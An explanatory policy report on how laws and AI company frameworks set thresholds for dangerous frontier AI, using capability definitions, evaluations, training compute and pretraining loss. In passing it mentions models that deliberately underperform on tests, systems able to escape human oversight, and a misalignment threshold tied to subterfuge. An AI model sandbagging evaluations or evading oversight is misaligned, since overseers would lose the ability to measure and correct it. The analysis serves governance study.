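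Current systems are difficult to classify. A model that can break into well-defended computers could plausibly circumvent the police or a security agency, and a court would have to decide whether the damage it could do was serious enough. The classification also depends on the government's defences, so a system might stop being superintelligent under the bill if the government patched its networks, even if the system itself hadn't changed.

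This makes the definition hard to apply before training. A developer would have to predict both what the system could do and how well the authorities could resist it. The government probably keeps secret much of the information needed for the second prediction. In practice, regulators would have to rely mainly on the restrictions on precursors, as they would under the American bill.

ControlAI has also supported a different definition in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the traits are joined by "and", a system that escaped oversight and disabled Britain's power grid would not count unless it could also upend international stability. Sobel's bill is much better on this point.

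The table applies the three main definitions to four cases. For S. 2938, it shows only whether each system counts as superintelligent, which would not make the system illegal.

| System | S. 2938 | S. 5493 | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose agent that can hack | Arguable | Banned | Arguable |
| Protein model that could help design a weapon | No | Banned | No, unless as a precursor |
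| Poker program that bluffs | No | Banned on a literal reading | No |
| Superhuman adviser that acts only when asked | No | Banned | Arguable |

Whether the British bill covers the adviser is arguable, because a human would have to use its advice against the authorities. The bill refers to the system's own capabilities, but a court might count the ability to tell someone exactly how to subvert a government as one of them.

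The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day the bill was presented that the government would not back it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

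Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that the British government added in October to its proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

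## How AI companies set thresholds for specific dangers

Several AI companies voluntarily restrict their models based on what the models can do. Their policies list dangers such as biological weapons and set a separate capability threshold for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for the rules on frontier AI in California, New York and the EU.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

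A company threshold is the middle of a chain of reasoning. For biological weapons made from known agents, the chain goes roughly like this:

1. Harm scenario: someone with a basic scientific education makes a known pathogen and kills a great many people.
2. Missing ability: most such people don't know how to do it, so a model that supplied the knowledge would make the scenario feasible.
3. Written threshold: in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the line if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
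4. Tests: nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or trials with harmless materials.
5. Judgement: people at the company decide what the results mean. At Anthropic the final decision belongs to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", while at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.
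6. Safeguards: the company restricts the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, along with controls on who may bypass them and protection against theft of the model.

The weakest link is usually between the third step and the fourth, because a model can do well on questions about laboratory work and still be little help in a laboratory. "Significantly" has no number attached either. Two evaluators could agree that a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 8% and disagree about whether it has crossed the line. (Some researchers would set numerical limits on risk instead.)

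The last step can fail even when the others work. Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover some conversations with contractors for the next eleven months. Anthropic has fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a report carried by Webull.

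### Three policies compared

The table summarises the thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, which has two levels, High and Critical. The Google DeepMind column follows the wording from September 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | High: gives novices meaningful help | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm |
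| Novel weapons | Replaces scarce experts | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| AI research | Fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or fully automates any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

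Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) merges AI research with misalignment, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons, and only the higher one requires the weapon to be novel. A model can explain a known pathogen from its published history, but creating a new one requires expertise that few people have. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could give a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes help that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic measures this help against a world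 with only the best AI models of 2023. If each model were instead compared with the previous one, a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any model crossing the threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI also mean different things by "automate". The second of Anthropic's two tests for AI research requires the pace of progress to double. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold could therefore meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's.

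The gap in Anthropic's column is surprising because its models are very good at finding software flaws, and the company does restrict them. Its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes one model sold in two forms. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company can add safeguards without a written threshold, but outsiders then have no stated standard to hold it to.

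All three companies assess a model separately for each danger, rather than defining a dangerous model by a single combination of traits. Each assessment has its own consequences, so a model that was expert in virology but poor at programming would need only biological safeguards. In the earlier terms, the policies join dangers with "or", so weakness in one field cannot offset strength in another.

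An individual threshold can still require several conditions at once. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions concern how people use a system, so a model could cross this threshold without changing if the company gave it a more important role.

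According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only specific, named threats. The requirement that a danger be measurable is the hardest to defend, because a danger that nobody knows how to test for can be just as serious. OpenAI does study some of the difficult cases separately, including models that deliberately do badly in tests.

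### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One clear success shows that a model can do something, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used the model badly. Testers can reduce this risk through good elicitation, which includes letting the model reason at length, giving it tools, training it further or letting it try many times. They can also test a version that rarely refuses requests, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

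Repeated attempts can change the result of an evaluation. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will probably fail on any one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Taking the best of several attempts is called best-of-N. In a review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as this one, but it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

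Statistics can put a limit on what a run of failures leaves open. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about:

3 ÷ *n*

A hundred failed attempts with no successes rule out a success rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%. At 1%, an attacker who could try 300 times and recognise a correct answer would succeed about 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attacker uses the model no better than the testers did.

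Testing may show that a model has an ability, show that it lacks it, or be inconclusive. A policy has to specify what happens when the result is inconclusive. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, with a set share of compute for elicitation and a safety margin for further growth. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, so uncertainty counted towards treating a threshold as crossed.

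It has become harder to show that a model is below the threshold for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied too much on subjective assessments. By August models were scoring close to full marks on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A study by the evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that such capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

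OpenAI faced the third case in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its unreleased Astra model. It had concluded this the night before from internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated High before release, and those of a model rated Critical during development as well. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. The company released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement. Its thresholds require added safeguards but do not ban a model that crosses them.

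### The biological decisions of 2026

During the year, Anthropic judged several models against its two biological thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's outside digest of the company's assessment, reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to have probably crossed the lower one. The model could save even experts substantial time. In the August risk report, the company did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, also treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

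A company may treat a model as reaching a threshold without proof that it does. If the company cannot show that the model is below the threshold, it may apply the safeguards anyway, so a list of models over the threshold includes some that companies are unsure about.

In a November post called *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Tests may measure today's model accurately but be a poor guide to the next one, especially if progress comes in jumps. The higher threshold is also very hard to test directly, because a full test would involve developing a new weapon. Evaluators have to test parts of the work and judge whether a model that can do those parts could do all of it.

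### What a trial with novices can show

The best evidence about the lower threshold would come from watching people attempt laboratory work with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a trial, the one with 153 novices mentioned earlier. It found no significant difference on core tasks. This is a serious challenge to inferring danger from a model's score on written questions, because laboratory work is much closer to the harm scenario.

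A trial can find "no significant difference" even if a model does "significantly help" people in the sense of a threshold, because the trial's phrase means only that chance could explain the difference between the groups. Suppose that the groups were equal in size and that 10% of the people without AI completed the tasks. If AI doubled that to 20%, most people would call the help significant, but a trial with 153 participants would detect it only about 40% of the time. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if AI raised the success rate to about 28%.

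A threshold also concerns what a model makes possible for anyone in a large population of users, including persistent users who work in groups, while a trial measures an average over a limited time. A result about novices does not apply to the higher threshold, which concerns well-funded teams with advanced training. The trial is good evidence that the models it tested did not give novices a very large advantage. It cannot show that models released a year later are below the lower threshold, and it does not contradict Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 5.5 as above that threshold.

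### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which the policy defines in two parts:

(observes OR expects) a doubled rate of progress AND automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling

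The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The doubling is relative to both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must double, not each researcher's output. If more compute and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at twice that rate brings the gain of two normal years, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

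In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used data from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

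METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, that range implies a yearly gain of between about 17-fold and 729-fold.

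The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

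METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. On these figures, the observed speed-up seems to have been still short of the threshold. If progress is at 2.0 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be at about 1.2 times the old rate, and the actual rate is only 1.7 times that. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the effects simply add up and the 80% is a subjective estimate.

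In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures can both be true. If the work that AI speeds up twelvefold once took 55% of the time needed for an advance, and the rest (such as waiting for training runs) goes no faster, overall progress only doubles.

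On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allowed this because it included the word "expect". If the policy had counted only observed progress, Anthropic could have waited for clearer data while its models kept helping to build their successors.

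Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the planned safeguards take a long time to build. They include ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers, and a complete record of the company's important internal AI development work that other AI systems would search for threats. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations about future models, and another company with the same data could expect those models to be less capable.

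It is also unclear which models the decision covers. Anthropic's policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, but the threshold is a rate of progress, which describes a company rather than any one model. The Sanders-Casar bill has the opposite problem, since it would ban any system able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, even if its developer's overall progress had hardly changed.

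### Companies as judges of their own models

The obvious criticism of these policies is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and loses money if they are unwelcome. It can also change what it must do when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general commitment, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

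Anthropic argues that one careful company cannot make the world safe, and that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Its account of the problem is reasonable, but this approach makes the thresholds less binding just when competition is strongest.

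The company also points to outside review. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

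Outside review also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the November study. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR took no payment for the study and kept control of its conclusions, but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

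Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Frontier Risk similarly criticises Google's framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

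Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until then, it can change its own thresholds. In April 2026 it revised the definition of its AI research threshold to clarify that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count either, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, as a critic would expect from a company approaching its own limit, but four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the stricter version.

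## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most laws on frontier AI start from training compute because capability is harder to measure. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give six reasons for using compute in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Compute corresponds to performance and so, roughly, to risk. No one can train a model without it. It is objective, a developer can estimate it in advance, and a regulator can verify it later. Large amounts also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

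The advance estimate is especially useful when duties begin before a model exists. New York's law, for example, covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. A developer could hardly comply if it had to wait for test results to know whether the law applied. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute is more closely related to performance than the number of parameters or the amount of data, and is hard to manipulate.

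### Counting the operations

The estimate for language models given earlier, C ≈ 6 × P × D, comes from counting operations per parameter. When a model processes a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. During training it also has to calculate how a change to each parameter would affect the prediction, and that takes about four more. Here are two cases:

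- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The second case matches Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table compares both with the main legal thresholds, starting with the European Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models.

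| Model | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 63 times the threshold | 63% of it | 6% of it |
| 405 billion parameters | 380 times the threshold | 3.8 times the threshold | 38% of it |

The smaller model would reach 10^25 if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The larger one would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

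A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time. For example, 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of full speed for 70 days, perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. A regulator can check one method against the other. If a developer reports the 405-billion-parameter model above but paid for twice as many hours of chip time as that model should need, the regulator has reason to ask about the difference.

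Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a design called "mixture of experts"), so P should count only the parameters in use. The American laws count every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, although an operation on 4-bit numbers does less work than one on 16-bit numbers. A developer that switches to lower precision could therefore reach the threshold with a less capable model.

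### Who uses which number

Most American rules use 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's presumption.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | In force | More than 10^25 | Irrelevant |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | More duties above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | More duties above $500 million |
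| Illinois' SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | More duties above $500 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | At least 10^26 | Not part of the compute test |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | More than 10^26 | No duties up to $50 million; more duties above $500 million |

South Korea's act took effect in January 2026 and leaves the compute threshold to a government decree. The third state law is Illinois's, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first to require independent safety audits. The Sanders-Casar bill would set the threshold for its pause on advanced systems at 10^25.

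The 405-billion-parameter model in the example would be in the EU's upper tier unless its provider successfully contested the presumption, but no American state law would cover it. A model can also enter the EU's upper tier without meeting the compute figure, whereas the three states' laws exclude any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, whatever it can do.

New York arrived at this rule in two steps. The first version, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, defined a frontier model as one that met either of two tests. In the New York State Senate's original text, a model met the first test if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It met the second if it was made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the second test applied only above a compute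 cost of $5 million. A "large developer" was a developer that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models.

The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains the cost floor or the distillation test. To qualify, a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations and be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the new revenue test for large developers is identical to California's.

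Removing the cost floor will matter more each year, because a floor like SB 1047's would have raised the effective compute threshold as prices fell. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold, so the cost per operation has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, a $100 million floor that matched 10^26 operations in 2024 would equal about 2 × 10^26 in 2026.

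Revenue tiers can exempt a developer with a powerful model and few customers. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before selling anything. New York would require it to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. But the state's civil penalties for neglecting these duties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not fine the startup under that provision.

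The federal draft is more lenient. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are named as sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which defines a frontier developer as one that has started training a frontier model *and* had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The startup would have no duties under the draft, even if its model were the most capable in the world. (The next section takes up the case for regulating developers instead of models.)

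### How better methods weaken a threshold

As the May draft of SB 1047 anticipated, better methods let developers match an older model with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ *g*^*t*

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match the old model's capability falls to 1/27 after three years, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That is less than the 70-billion-parameter model in the example used, and well below even the EU's threshold. The old model would be covered, but an equally capable new one would not.

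The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the rate. The last two columns of the table show each estimate applied to the old 10^26 model.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Improvement over three years | Compute then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: the requirement halves every eight months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
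| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2025 | 4 times | 64 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The estimates are close, but they may not apply equally to every developer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In one hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. An efficiency gain measured at the frontier may therefore overstate how much compute a smaller developer can save.

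Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress in a small-scale experiment. They combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on them with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a 27-fold gain takes about five years instead of three.

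The experiment left out whatever companies keep secret and used about a ten-millionth of the compute at which American laws start to apply, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. But it shows how a compute threshold can stop tracking capability even when no one is evading it. Most of the improvement came from cleaner and better-chosen data, which a count of operations does not measure.

### Ability that the count leaves out

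Distillation can save far more compute than a year of ordinary progress. In the trial by Burden and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher average ability score than GPT-4o. Training a model of that size on a billion tokens of another model's answers takes 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 8 × 10^19 operations. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, that costs less than $100, apart from the cost of training the original model and generating the answers. New York's deleted test would not have covered such a model either, because its $5 million floor limited it to distillation on a very large scale.

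The laws deal better with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. New York and the federal draft both add the compute used for reinforcement learning, and for any fine-tuning by the developer, to the compute used in the original training run. This stops a developer from escaping the law by labelling part of its training as something else. But counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning does not make it a good guide to how much ability that training adds.

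*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

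Compute used when a model runs is even harder to account for in a training threshold. A model can answer quickly or reason at length, and users can run it many times and keep the best result, all without changing its training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from the 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^17 operations. That is less than a forty-millionth of the compute used to train it, but the model could need that reasoning to solve a hard problem.

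Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. The changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One index, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not measure the skills that recent training has emphasised.

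A law could also count the compute used to run a model, and Aguirre's proposed ban includes a limit of 10^20 operations per second. But while developers can estimate training compute in advance, they can't estimate how much compute their customers will use, because the user often decides how long a model reasons.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of a different measure, pretraining loss, which describes what the first stage of training has achieved. To calculate it, a developer shows the model text it has not seen before and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is:

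loss = −(average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the losses OpenAI had measured for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The fit left out OpenAI's newest internal model.

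The loss may have begun to fall faster because OpenAI used much more compute or because it found better methods. A compute threshold would capture an increase in compute, but better methods could have improved the models faster than their operation counts suggest. The loss figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. If so, the steep fall is partly OpenAI catching up, and the rate should not last. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, since all the data come from one developer and the steep part covers less than a year.

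The result may also come from flaws in the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the result.

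The flat part of the graph is a problem for regulating by loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

### Would loss be a better measure?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, thinks loss is a better guide than compute because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without changing the number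 of operations.

Anthropic responded by publishing its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is difficult to do safely, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

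Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens and on which text the tester chooses. A regulator could partly solve this by setting a common test, but it would have to keep the text secret so that developers couldn't train on it. For now, loss measures the results of pretraining better than compute does, but compute is easier to write into a law, and neither measures the abilities added after pretraining.

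### How many models will each threshold catch?

Because frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, more and more models will exceed any fixed compute threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% ranges). By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. That number would have to more than triple in three and a half years to reach the low end of the forecast, which looks likely.

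Such counts are uncertain because leading companies often do not publish their training compute. Outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware or from the performance of the finished model. A regulator with a right to ask for the figures would know more, and the EU's requirement that companies notify the Commission provides some of that information.

The growing count shows that two purposes of a threshold conflict. The threshold would have to rise about fivefold a year, along with frontier compute, to keep covering only the most advanced models, but fall about threefold a year, as methods improve, to keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 1.25 × 10^28 for the first purpose and 3.7 × 10^24 for the second. These figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a legislature cannot serve both purposes with one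 number for long.

Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 newly covered models a year. This threshold works well for tracking advancement, but it would stop covering a dangerous model once another model was trained with more than ten times as much compute. Developers would also have to know the size of their competitors' largest runs.

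A compute threshold is slow to update when it is written into a statute. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise lawmakers from 2027 on redefining the law's scope, but lawmakers must make any change themselves. New York's new oversight office can also recommend updates in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself.

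### The supercomputer precedent

US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so powerful that the government restricted its export.

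The government kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS for the same group of countries in 2002, a 95-fold increase in six years.

Raising the MTOPS limit could not fix the measure, because buyers could connect many ordinary machines, each below the limit, and get the performance of a controlled supercomputer. The theoretical speed of a single machine was therefore a poor guide to how much computing power its owner had. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance.

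Training compute avoids one of these problems because it counts all the computation used to train a model, however many machines share the work. But it could similarly become less meaningful if developers build capable systems by distilling other models, or by combining several smaller ones and letting them reason for longer, because the size of any single training run would then matter less. The precedent also suggests that political pressure mostly raises thresholds, since governments hear complaints from companies caught by an outdated limit but not about the models it misses.

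### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold only to flag models for closer scrutiny, and they would include a way to update it. On this view, a compute threshold can be useful even if it is often wrong.

Critics reply that later tests can correct only one of the filter's two kinds of error. The tests can clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, but they can't catch a dangerous model that stays below it, because nobody tests that model. Small distilled models and specialised biological models pose this problem.

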